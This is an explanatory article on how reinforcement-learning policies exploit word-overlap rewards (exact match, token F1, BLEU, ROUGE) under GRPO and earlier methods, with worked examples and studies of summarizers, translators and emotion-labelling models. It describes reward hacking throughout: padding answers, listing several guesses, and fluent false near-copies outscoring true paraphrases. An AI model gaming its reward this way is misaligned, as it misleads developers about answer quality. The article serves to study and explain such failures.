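# Reward hacking of word-overlap metrics in reinforcement learning, and the move to language-model judges for factual answers

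## Rewards, reference answers and the metrics that compare them

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model answers questions, a program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model is called the policy, a rule that turns a prompt into a probability distribution over possible answers, and the score is called the reward. When a question has a known answer, a developer can store it as a reference answer and reward the policy for the words its answer shares with the reference. These overlap rewards are based on BLEU, ROUGE, exact match and token F1, which researchers built years earlier to grade translations, summaries and reading tests.

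Policies learn to raise overlap rewards without answering better, which is a case of reward hacking. Word overlap is also a poor test of whether a long answer is true. Many developers have therefore moved to judges, which are language models prompted or trained to grade another model's answers. A judge reads the question and the answer, usually with a reference answer or a set of documents, and returns a verdict or score that can serve as the reward.

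### The training loop

*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a question from a dataset of real Google searches: "When did the first tourist travel into space?" The dataset's reference answer is "April 28, 2001". A policy picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. The training program draws several answers, computes a reward for each, and adjusts the policy's weights to make the higher-scoring answers more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. It then repeats the process with the next batch of questions.

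"Better-scoring" needs a standard of comparison. A popular way to set one is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, introduced. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of the answers to the same question. The advantage of answer i is

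Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the answer's reward, and the mean and the standard deviation run over the rewards in its group. The advantage sets how strongly the update reinforces the answer. A positive value pushes up the probability of every token (word or piece of a word) in the answer, and a negative value pushes it down. For each token the program multiplies the advantage by a ratio: the token's probability under the updated policy, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. Once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, further movement earns nothing, so one batch cannot carry the policy far.

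Suppose the policy gives four answers to the question about the space tourist: "April 28, 2001", "April 28, 2002", "2001" and "July 20, 1969". If the reward is 1 for an answer identical to the reference and 0 otherwise, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. Their standard deviation is 0.5 if we divide by n − 1, as Wan and colleagues do. The first answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.5 = 1.5, and the other three get −0.5 each. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers per question, and Wan and colleagues used groups of eight.

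If every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the question adds nothing to the update. This happens often with all-or-nothing rewards, because some questions are very easy for the policy and others are much too hard. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups that contain at least one right and one wrong answer. A graded reward, which gives partial credit, breaks such ties.

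Partial credit also has a drawback. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so a group scoring 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 gets the same advantages as one scoring 0, 0, 0 and 1. An extra 0.01 of overlap can therefore affect the policy as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Wan and colleagues list the extra weight on groups with narrow spreads among GRPO's known biases, though a variant without the division brought no clear gain in their experiments.

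*DeepSeekMath* also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model, a common way to guard against over-optimizing a flawed reward. Several later projects leave the penalty out, including *Reasoning Curriculum*, which does so to encourage exploration. The calculation doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. *DeepSeekMath* used a trained scoring model, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) uses a rule-based checker, and a count of overlapping words could also be used.

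### Exact match and token F1

The all-or-nothing reward in the example is exact match. It became a standard score for question answering along with token F1 through *SQuAD* (2016), a dataset of more than 100,000 reading-comprehension questions on Wikipedia articles. The scorer first strips punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is then the percentage of answers identical to any one of the reference answers. Token F1 treats the answer and the reference as bags of tokens, which keep repeats but lose word order, and computes

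P = shared tokens / tokens in the answer

R = shared tokens / tokens in the reference

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the precision and R is the recall. If a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 is used. A system's score is its average over all questions, and the purpose of the score was to rank systems. A simple statistical model reached 51.0% F1 on the test set, against 86.8% for people. People scored only 77.0% on exact match, mostly because one person included an inessential phrase that another left out. For example, "monsoon trough" compared with "movement of the monsoon trough" scores 0 on exact match and 0.67 on token F1.

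Partial credit of this sort looks like an improvement until one applies it to the four answers about the space tourist.

| Answer | Exact match | Advantage | Token F1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 28, 2001 | 1 | +1.5 | 1.00 | +1.1 |
| April 28, 2002 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.67 | +0.3 |
| 2001 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.50 | −0.1 |
| July 20, 1969 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.00 | −1.3 |

Under token F1, the update makes a false date more likely and a true but less precise answer less likely. It still reinforces the correct date most, so a policy that can find that date will probably come to favour it. The problem is worse when no answer in the group is right, because the update then reinforces the wrong answer whose wording is closest to the reference. Wan and colleagues found such scores in practice, such as 0.67 for "June 16, 1909" against the reference "June 16, 1911".

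Small differences between implementations matter once a policy trains against them. Wan and colleagues compute token F1 over sets, so a repeated word counts once. Against a reference of three different words, one of which is "2001", the answers "2001" and "2001 2001 2001" both score 0.50. *SQuAD* counts each repetition, which lowers the second answer's score to 0.33.

### BLEU and ROUGE

A sentence has many good translations, so exact match is useless for grading translators. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed to count how many of a translation's n-grams, meaning runs of n consecutive words, also occur in one or more human translations. Plain precision breaks down on nonsense. The candidate "the the the the the the the" scores 7/7 against "The cat is on the mat", since every one of its words occurs there. BLEU therefore clips each count at the largest number of times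 the n-gram occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice, and the score falls to 2/7. The full metric combines the clipped precisions for n = 1 to 4:

pₙ = clipped n-gram matches / n-grams in the candidate

BLEU = BP · exp(¼ (log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄))

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

BP is the brevity penalty, c is the length of the candidate text and r is the length of the closest reference. Without the penalty, very short output would score highest. For example, the candidate "of the" has perfect 1-gram and 2-gram precision against three references of 16 to 18 words. Scored on its own, it gets a brevity penalty of e⁻⁷, or about 0.0009.

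Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU as a quick substitute for human grading, which took weeks or months when developers needed to check the effect of daily changes. They scored three translation programs and two human translators on 500 sentences. BLEU ranked the five in the same order as the human graders did, and its correlation with the ratings of English speakers was 0.99. They noted that BLEU has to agree with people only when averaged over a test corpus, and that scores for single sentences will often disagree with human judgment. For example, a system that writes "East Asian economy" loses heavily if all the references happen to read "economy of East Asia". The method still works for comparing systems because such accidents affect them all alike and cancel out.

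ROUGE answered the same need in summarization, where even a simple manual evaluation for a yearly contest would have taken more than 3,000 hours. Lin, in *ROUGE*, turned the count around in 2004 and measured recall:

ROUGE-N = reference n-grams that the summary matches / all n-grams in the references

A second version, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has length L, the reference m words and the summary n words, then

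R = L/m, P = L/n, ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P)

where β sets the weight of recall. Lin's example takes "police killed the gunman" as the reference. "Police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one 2-gram with it, so ROUGE-2 cannot separate them. ROUGE-L with β = 1 gives them 0.75 and 0.50.

Token F1 measures n-gram overlap with n = 1. With a single reference, its precision is BLEU's clipped 1-gram precision and its recall is ROUGE-1, apart from differences in how they treat punctuation and articles. Token F1 ignores word order, so "The gunman killed police" would get a perfect score against Lin's reference, "police killed the gunman", even though it swaps the killer and the victim.

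The contests that used ROUGE set β so high that only recall counted. Adding words to a summary can never lower its recall, but the contests also specified the length of the summaries, from about 10 to 400 words, which limited padding. A training run has no target length unless the developer sets one.

### From measuring systems to training them

Overlap metrics were attractive as rewards mainly because they are inexpensive and fast. The usual alternative, a reward model, is a network trained on large numbers of human preferences, and it is expensive to build and slow to run. An overlap metric needs only a reference answer, which question-answering datasets already contain. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that scoring answers with BLEU could be up to 48 times faster than with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Overlap metrics are also deterministic, so the same answer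 to the same question always earns the same reward. Anyone can recompute that reward and see which words produced it.

Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, point out that a text metric usually grades a finished text and is not differentiable token by token, so ordinary gradient training cannot trace the score back to the words that earned it. Reinforcement learning suits such metrics because it requires only the score. Their software library offered BLEU and ROUGE as ready-made rewards, some years after the first summarizers were trained on ROUGE. Token F1 later became the usual choice for agents that search the web and return short answers. Wan and colleagues report that it is more common there than exact match, which rejects correct answers in different words.

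GRPO, however, relies on BLEU scores for single answers, which Papineni and colleagues did not vouch for. It compares each answer's score with those of a few others. Chance differences in wording, which average out when systems are compared over 500 sentences, therefore decide which answer the update reinforces. BLEU also multiplies its four precisions together, so a single answer with no matching 4-gram scores zero. Chang and colleagues had to smooth the precisions to avoid that. In addition, the systems in the original comparison had not been trained to maximize BLEU.

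### Reward hacking

A reward stands in for something the developer cannot measure directly, and training optimizes the stand-in. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, across the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. Because that set includes many policies no training run would reach, the theorem shows that a hack exists but not whether training will find it.

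In practice the term also covers a policy that raises its reward without getting better at what the developer meant the reward to measure, even if its answers get no worse. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to compression. A reward reduces many qualities of an answer to one number, so very different answers can get the same score, and training favors whichever is easiest to produce. They connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. An overlap reward leaves out meaning. Using a language-model judge instead narrows that gap, but Wang and colleagues count AI judges as proxies too, with blind spots that a policy can learn to exploit.

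### Grounding and factuality

Developers also need to define what they want from a factual answer, because researchers use "hallucination" for two different faults. One is a lack of grounding, when the documents supplied with the question don't support what the answer states. The other is a lack of factuality, when the answer is false, whatever the documents say. An answer that repeats an error in its source is grounded but not factual. If the model instead adds a true fact from memory, the answer is factual but not fully grounded.

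Usage varies, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses "factuality" both for accuracy with respect to a given context and for accuracy with respect to world knowledge. The distinction matters because models can rank differently on the two. On questions that models had to answer from memory, OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 30.7%. When the task was to write a long answer fully supported by a supplied document, o3 scored 36.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 69.9%. The original version of the grounding test, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), also disqualifies answers that do not fulfil the user's request, since an answer can be well supported by the document without addressing what the user asked.

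The same confusion arises with a short reference answer, which acts as a very small document. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) gives two rules for flagging an answer. The faithfulness rule flags an answer if the reference does not support every claim in it. The factual-correctness rule flags it only if a claim contradicts the reference or a specific claim is false. In the space tourist example, both rules pass "April 28, 2001" and flag "April 28, 2002". Both also flag the right date with "aboard an American shuttle" added. Only the faithfulness rule flags the right date with "aboard a Russian Soyuz" added, because that detail is true but the reference does not mention it.

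Valjakka and colleagues say that many studies of hallucination detection aimed at factual correctness but in effect applied the faithfulness rule. Some of these studies label an answer correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference passes a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5, depending on the study. An overlap metric compares the answer only with the reference. "Aboard a Russian Soyuz" and "aboard an American shuttle" each add four words that the reference lacks, so both lower the precision by the same amount, even though the first is true and the second is false.

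## How trained policies exploit word overlap

A policy can often raise an overlap reward by writing more, writing less or listing several guesses, without learning anything more about the question. Which change raises the reward most depends on the metric.

### The cheapest way to raise each score

Recall is the easiest score to inflate because extra words can never lower it, so a policy trained on recall alone should write as much as the length limit permits. A doubtful word tends to lower precision, so the safest answer under that metric is the one or two words most likely to match. BLEU uses a brevity penalty to discourage such short answers. Exact match prevents both strategies because one extra or missing word reduces the score to zero, so the policy can only guess the most likely wording.

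Token F1 combines precision and recall, so one might expect the two weaknesses to cancel out. They do so only in part. If the answer has a words, the reference has r words and the two share m, the formula simplifies to

F1 = 2m / (a + r)

Suppose the policy adds a word that has probability q of matching one more word in the reference. The expected score becomes 2(m + q)/(a + r + 1), which is higher than before if q is greater than F1/2. Padding is therefore more likely to help when the score is low. At an F1 of 0.16, an extra word raises the expected score if its chance of matching is above 8%, while at an F1 of 0.80 the chance must be above 40%. Similarly, cutting a word raises the expected score if its chance of matching is less than half the current score.

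A policy can also exploit F1 by listing several candidate answers. Suppose the reference is a single year, which the policy has narrowed down to 1911 or 1912. Writing "1911 1912" gives a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so it scores 2/3 whichever year is right. Writing only one year, which is right with probability p, scores p on average, so listing both scores higher whenever p is below 2/3. The third word in "1911 or 1912" lowers the score to 1/2, so the policy gets a higher reward for a bare list than for wording that expresses uncertainty. With ten equally likely candidates, listing them all scores 0.18, while picking one scores 0.10 on average.

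GRPO would reinforce this habit. Suppose the policy samples eight answers, of which four name 1911, three name 1912 and one names both. The group's average reward is 0.58 if 1911 is right and 0.46 if 1912 is right. The answer that names both scores 0.67, so it gets a positive advantage in either case. The update makes such answers more likely, although the policy has learned nothing about the date and a reader still doesn't know the year.

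### A summarizer trained on ROUGE

Researchers saw overlap rewards damage a model's writing well before GRPO existed. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained small recurrent networks to summarize CNN and Daily Mail news articles in a few sentences. They first used supervised learning, training the networks to predict each next word of the reference summaries, and then reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward.

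For each article the training program produced two summaries. The first, ŷ, took the most probable word at every step, and the second, yˢ, drew its words at random from the model's distribution. The loss to minimize was

L_RL = (r(ŷ) − r(yˢ)) · Σₜ log p(yₜˢ)

where r is the reward and the sum runs over the log probabilities of the sampled words. If the sampled summary scores higher than the greedy one, training makes it more likely, and if it scores lower, training makes it less likely. The method has the name "self-critical" because the model's own greedy output sets the standard, a job that the group average does in GRPO.

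Paulus and colleagues then had people rate summaries of 100 test articles without knowing which model had written each one. Five people scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the important parts of the article.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
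| Reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both losses mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Reinforcement learning alone gave the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the least readable summaries. The most common fault was a run of short, broken sentences near the end. One summary ends "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." but scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the supervised model's summary of the same article scored 41.58. At test time, no model could use the same three-word sequence twice in a summary, which prevented padding with repeated phrases but not with broken sentences.

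The same summary also gets its facts wrong. The article is about the racing driver Jenson Button, who failed to start the Bahrain Grand Prix. According to the reference, Lewis Hamilton had out-qualified and finished ahead of his teammate Nico Rosberg at every race that season. The summary still earns ROUGE credit for repeating much of that wording, even though it makes Button the subject and so wrongly puts him ahead of Rosberg in a race he did not start.

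Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The summaries then almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped in mid-sentence. The paper gives no explanation, but a possible reason is the way F1 is calculated. The supervised model's ROUGE-2 score was about 0.15. If the reward was an F1 score, as the published results are, an extra 2-gram would raise the expected reward with only a 7% or 8% chance of matching the reference summary. With ROUGE-L, on which the supervised model scored about 0.35, an extra word would need about an 18% chance of matching to do the same.

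Their remedy was to keep the supervised loss, L_ML, in the mix:

L_mixed = γ · L_RL + (1 − γ) · L_ML, with γ = 0.9984

The weight is lopsided partly because it has to make up for the different sizes of the two losses. The mixed model got the best ratings for both readability and relevance. Its ROUGE-1 score was 1.3 points lower than that of pure reinforcement learning, and only 0.2 points lower on a second dataset, from the *New York Times*. The supervised term favors word sequences that resemble human writing, which explains the better sentences, but it doesn't check facts. The mixed model's summary of the Bahrain article contains the fluent but false sentence "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain".

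### Higher BLEU, same ratings

A year earlier, Google had tried the same thing in translation, with a milder outcome. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, considered BLEU unsuitable for single sentences and designed a substitute, GLEU. It counts matching n-grams of one to four tokens and takes the lower of precision and recall, which amounts to

GLEU = matching n-grams / n-grams in the longer of the two texts

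This score is harder to inflate than F1. Shortening a translation that is already shorter than the reference can't raise it. Padding one that is already longer raises it only if the extra n-grams match at a higher rate than the current score, whereas under F1 they need only match at more than half the current score. Training compared each sampled translation's reward with the mean reward of 15 samples, much as GRPO does, and kept a supervised term in the loss.

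Training to maximize GLEU raised a single model's BLEU score from 38.95 to 39.92 on English-to-French translation. On English to German, the score fell from 24.67 to 24.60, although it had risen by about 0.4 on the development data. The researchers then combined eight English-to-French models and asked people to rate translations of 500 sentences from 0 to 6. Reinforcement learning had raised the combined system's BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16, but its average rating fell from 4.46 to 4.44.

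Wu and colleagues offer several possible explanations: the sample was small, a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too slight for people to notice, and BLEU may not track what people value. Their figures allow a rough check of the second explanation. An older phrase-based system had a BLEU score of 37.0 and a rating of 3.87, so between it and the new system, each additional BLEU point corresponded to about 0.18 rating points. At that rate, reinforcement learning should have raised the rating by about 0.14. Noise in 500 ratings could easily hide a difference that small, so the experiment doesn't establish that the policy exploited the metric. The reward did rise without a visible benefit, which is why the researchers left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data.

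### Whether the reward causes the gain

A metric can also rise for reasons unrelated to the reward. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German-to-English system with BLEU as the reward, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the run with a reward of 1 for every translation, the score reached 30.72.

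Choshen and colleagues' explanation starts from the simplest form of policy gradient training, which raises the probability of each sampled word in proportion to its reward. If all rewards are positive, training pushes up the probability of every sampled word, and the words sampled most often are those the model already prefers. The distribution becomes more concentrated on those words, which Choshen and colleagues call the peakiness effect. Earlier work had linked more concentrated distributions to better scores. In the BLEU run, the average entropy of the model's next-word distribution, a measure of how spread out it is, fell from 3.45 to 2.82.

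They also simulated choosing a single word from a vocabulary of 30,715, with a noise-free reward that was always highest for the right word. After 100,000 updates, the right word had become the most probable only if it had started as the second most probable. This limits exploits as well as improvements, because training can only reinforce an exploit that the policy already produces occasionally.

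Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, disputed the conclusion. They suspected that the constant reward had looked good because the model had little left to learn from data it had already seen. When they trained on familiar data, no method gained more than about 0.5 BLEU. When they adapted a model trained on one collection of texts to another, a BLEU reward raised its BLEU score from 20.35 to as much as 24.86 with basic policy gradient methods, and to 27.08 with a method that compares five samples per sentence. A constant reward made the model worse at the normal learning rate and improved it by only 0.09 BLEU at a tenth of that rate.

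The reply is convincing evidence that the reward steers the policy, at least when there is something to learn. The original objection also applies less to GRPO, because a constant reward gives every answer an advantage of zero. But Kiegeland and Kreutzer used BLEU both as the reward and as the measure of success, and had no human raters. Their results don't show whether the translations got better or only matched the references more closely.

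### Pushing ROUGE harder

Summarization researchers compared ROUGE with human ratings and found that, like BLEU, it is much less reliable for single texts than for averages over many texts. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) used human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. They concluded that ROUGE can hardly identify the summaries people like and therefore severely misleads policies trained on it.

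Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tested how summary quality changes as optimization for ROUGE gets stronger. They used best-of-N sampling, which samples N summaries of a Reddit post from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. The model's weights stay fixed, and a larger N means stronger optimization. The researchers scored summaries with either ROUGE or a reward model trained on human comparisons, increased N up to 2,048, and asked people to compare the winning summaries with the reference summaries. With ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward model, and then declined faster.

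Best-of-N is probably a fair stand-in for training. Stiennon and colleagues found that it gave about the same quality as reinforcement learning when both had reached the same average reward. The learned reward could also be exploited. When they trained policies hard against an early version of it, its scores ended up negatively correlated with human preferences.

ROUGE also became less useful as the summaries improved. When people compared two summaries from supervised models, ROUGE matched their choice about 57% of the time. For summaries from a model trained on human feedback, this fell to about 50%, the level of chance, while the learned reward matched their choice 62% of the time. One likely reason is that these summaries were already better than the references. People preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written references about 65% of the time, even after an adjustment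 for length. Rewarding similarity to a worse reference pulls the policy toward text that people like less.

References can also contain claims that the source doesn't support. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, people rated the reference summaries 5.54 out of 7 and the first three sentences of the article 6.23, though most of the gap is because the three sentences were longer. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases in which people strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 10 of them, the reference included information that wasn't in the article. To match those words, a policy would have to make the same unsupported claim.

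### Evidence from recent models

The clearest recent case is *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to list the emotions of the person in a video clip without a fixed vocabulary. Human annotators had listed emotion words for each training clip, and the GRPO reward was an F1 score between their list and the model's.

The matching is looser than plain word overlap. *AffectGPT-R1* (2026), an earlier version of the paper, describes a scorer that reduces "happier" and "happiness" to "happy", merges synonyms such as "joyful" into the same word, and maps the result to a broader category on an emotion wheel, a chart that groups related emotions. The scorer then removes duplicates, computes precision and recall, and averages the F1 scores from five wheels.

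The model learned to write long lists of emotion words. A synonym of a word already on the list costs nothing, because the scorer merges the two before it counts, and a word with a new meaning might match something. The lists took longer to generate and were harder to read. Lian and colleagues responded by multiplying the reward by a length penalty whenever the model listed more words than the reference. With n words in the model's list and m in the reference, they tried

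P₁ = 1/(n − m + 1), P₂ = m/n, P₃ = log m / log n

For a list of six words against a reference of three, the penalties and the resulting test scores were as follows.

| Penalty | Reward multiplied by | Test score | Mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 68.39 | – |
| P₃ | 0.61 | 68.05 | 68.00 ± 0.10 |
| P₂ | 0.50 | 67.79 | 68.05 ± 0.33 |
| P₁ | 0.25 | 67.60 | 67.74 ± 0.15 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists. Lian and colleagues advise against P₁, which made the reward deteriorate during training, and consider P₃ the mildest. However, P₃ isn't the mildest for every clip. If the reference has only one word, log m is zero, and any longer list gets no reward.

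Padding the lists added little to the score. A supervised model trained on the same data reached 62.84, so most of the gain from reinforcement learning remained once the lists were short again. It is unclear whether a penalty for drifting from the starting model would have prevented the exploit. *AffectGPT-R1* had removed that penalty because it limited performance.

A similar pattern appeared in a model that writes critiques of other models' answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the model, whose reward depended partly on how well its critiques matched critiques by people. When the measure was recall, the model wrote far too many critiques, and its benchmark results got worse as its reward went up. With an F1-based measure and longer training, it repeated identical critiques. The developers then changed the prompt that compares critiques so that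 it checks for repetition first. Because the matching used a prompt, this is again a case of recall and F1 without literal word overlap.

GRPO can ruin a model's output when the reward permits it. In *MO-GRPO* (2025), a study of training on several rewards at once, a Llama model learning to translate into Chinese often produced text that wasn't Chinese. This raised one reward, TRank, at the expense of the other, a learned similarity score called BLEURT. Neither reward counts shared n-grams.

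There is little direct evidence that modern language models exploit ROUGE, BLEU or token F1, although developers do use such rewards with GRPO. *AVIATOR* (2025), a project that plants security flaws in program code to build training data, uses CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU for code. Chang and colleagues trained on BLEU with good results, and Wan and colleagues found that token F1 misjudges some answers from search agents. But no published GRPO run appears to show that training on ROUGE ruins a current model's prose, as it did the summarizer's in 2017.

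The damage is probably less visible today, because current models start out far more fluent than the networks of 2017 and many training runs penalize drift from the starting model. When Ramamurthy and colleagues trained a model without this penalty to continue film reviews in a positive tone, it easily reached a high reward, but its text became less natural. They also scored every task on several metrics, so that a policy couldn't look good by exploiting just one. A fluent answer that is a little too long, or that names two candidates when the question asks for one, could still get past both safeguards.

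## Why word overlap cannot tell a true long answer from a false one

Word overlap can give misleading rewards even when a policy never pads its answers or lists several guesses. This is because the metrics compare wording, and a false answer can share far more words with the reference than a true one.

### A false copy and a true paraphrase

Suppose the reference answer to a question about a drug trial is "The trial enrolled 240 patients and found no benefit." The policy samples a false answer, "The trial enrolled 240 patients and found a benefit," and a true one, "Among the study's 240 participants, the drug did not help."

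If we count every word, the reference and the false answer have nine words each and share eight, so the false answer's token F1 is 2 × 8/(9 + 9) = 8/9, or 0.89. The true answer has ten words and shares only "the" and "240" with the reference, so it scores 2 × 2/(10 + 9) = 4/19, or 0.21. Removing the articles first, as the *SQuAD* scorer does, widens the gap: the false answer scores 14/15, or 0.93, and the true answer 1/8, or 0.13. The other overlap metrics don't score the true answer higher either.

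| Metric | False near-copy | True paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.89 | 0.21 |
| ROUGE-L (β = 1) | 0.89 | 0.21 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| BLEU | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |

In a group of just these two answers, GRPO gives the false one an advantage of +0.71 and the true one −0.71. Sampling a word-for-word copy of the reference as well helps only a little. In a group with that copy, the false answer and two true paraphrases that score 0.21 each, the advantages are +0.99, +0.73, −0.86 and −0.86. The update makes the copy more likely, but also makes the false answer more likely and both true paraphrases less likely. Most of the reward depends on phrasing, and getting the result of the trial right adds only 0.11.

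Word overlap fails partly because it gives every word the same weight. "No" decides the meaning of the reference but counts for as much as "the" or "and". Token F1 also ignores word order, so an answer loses no points for attaching the right numbers to the wrong things.

### What length does to the score

If an answer copies an n-word reference except for one wrong word, its token F1 is 1 − 1/n. The error lowers the score by 0.11 in a nine-word answer and by 0.005 in a 200-word answer, even if the wrong word is the date or the dose. Leaving out a "not" lowers it even less. One more matching "of" elsewhere makes up for either error. In the 200-word answer, getting a whole ten-word sentence wrong lowers the score by at most 0.05.

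Sampled answers are rarely near-copies of one another, which makes the error even harder to detect. Suppose eight answers of 200 words each share between 60 and 100 words with a 200-word reference. Their scores run from 0.30 to 0.50, with a standard deviation of perhaps 0.07. One wrong word then changes an answer's advantage by about 0.07, while ordinary differences in phrasing can change it by 1 or more. GRPO would magnify the error only if the answers were otherwise almost identical.

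A difference in length between answer and reference causes a separate problem. For an answer of a words and a reference of r words, the highest possible score is

F1 ≤ 2 · min(a, r) / (a + r)

The reference for the question about the first space tourist has three words. A correct 50-word answer that includes the full date scores at most 6/53, or 0.11, while the wrong date "April 28, 2002" scores 0.67. Similarly, if the reference has 200 words, a correct and sufficient 20-word answer scores at most 0.18. The reward therefore depends partly on how close the answer is in length to the reference.

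### One reference among many good answers

An open question such as "What causes traffic?" has many good answers, and the reference is only one of them. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) showed that ROUGE-L scores are not very informative for such questions. Their system topped the public leaderboard for ELI5, a collection of questions and paragraph-length answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They then scored two baselines that don't try to answer the question. One repeats the question five times, and the other returns a random answer from the training data.

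| Output | ROUGE-L on validation questions |
|---|---|
| RAG, an earlier system | 16.1 |
| Random training answer | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, an earlier system | 18.5 |
| Question repeated five times | 20.0 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |
| Closest pair of human answers | 26.2 |

Repeating the question as the answer scored higher on word overlap than RAG and BART + DPR, two systems that look up documents before they answer. On the test questions, it still beat RAG but scored slightly below BART + DPR. The new system outscored the longest human answer, but in 203 comparisons people preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%. For a question about shielding electronics, a random answer about internet "fast lanes" scored 19.4, while a human answer about the right subject scored 18.6.

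The human answers overlap so little partly because Reddit users can read earlier answers and may choose to add something different. The people who compared the answers also found it hard to check technical claims outside their own field, but they told the researchers that the machine's answers eventually went off topic, which takes no expertise to notice.

A system can also get a good ROUGE-L score without grounding its answers in the documents it is given. Krishna and colleagues' system led the leaderboard but largely ignored its documents. When they gave it random Wikipedia paragraphs instead of relevant ones, its score fell only from 24.4 to 24.2. People only slightly preferred the answers written with relevant paragraphs (40% to 33%, with the rest ties).

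### Choosing between two similar answers

GRPO compares answers from a single policy, which usually differ less than a human answer and a machine's. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested metrics on close comparisons. Its dataset contains 1,618 English and Chinese questions from ELI5 and exam papers, with 7,323 pairs of answers. Experts checked that each reference answer covered the key points. The researchers picked human answers with similar upvotes or exam marks, and generated others with two language models of similar ability. Annotators then looked for the reference's key points in both answers and chose the more accurate and complete one, or declared a tie.

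| Evaluator | Agreement with the annotators' choice |
|---|---|
| Three other people with doctorates | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% |
| o1-mini | 60.9% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% |
| BERTScore | 53.3% |
| ROUGE-1 | 52.6% |
| Length alone | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.2% |

ROUGE-1 did only five points better than a rule based on length. With ties excluded, it agreed with the annotators 55.7% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. BERTScore, which compares learned representations of words instead of their spelling, was hardly better. Fan and colleagues explain, much as in the arithmetic above, that two long answers on the same topic share many words and that the extra text leaves the key information as a small part of each answer.

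GPT-5 was only ten points ahead of ROUGE-1 and 17 points behind people, and Llama 3.1 70B did worse than the length rule. The language models had trouble with ties, and the best of seven recognized only 9% of the English ones and 15% of the Chinese ones. The pairs are also hard by design, and GPT-5 did better (68.9%) on an older set of expert comparisons. The annotators considered completeness as well as accuracy, so these figures don't isolate the ability to spot a false statement.

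### ROUGE as a label for hallucination

A more direct test is possible with the ROUGE-L labels that many studies use to evaluate hallucination detectors.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE-L labels, using a threshold of 0.3, to the judgments of three people on 200 answers to Google search questions. ROUGE-L flagged 96% of the answers that people considered wrong, but only 40% of the answers it flagged were wrong. A judge based on GPT-4o mini also flagged 96% of the wrong answers, and 74% of the answers it flagged were wrong. The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so both probably do better on ordinary answers.

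Differences in length explain many of the false alarms. An answer more than about 5.7 times as long as the reference scores below 0.3 even if it contains every word of the reference. In *The Illusion of Progress*, answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the threshold, whether or not they were true.

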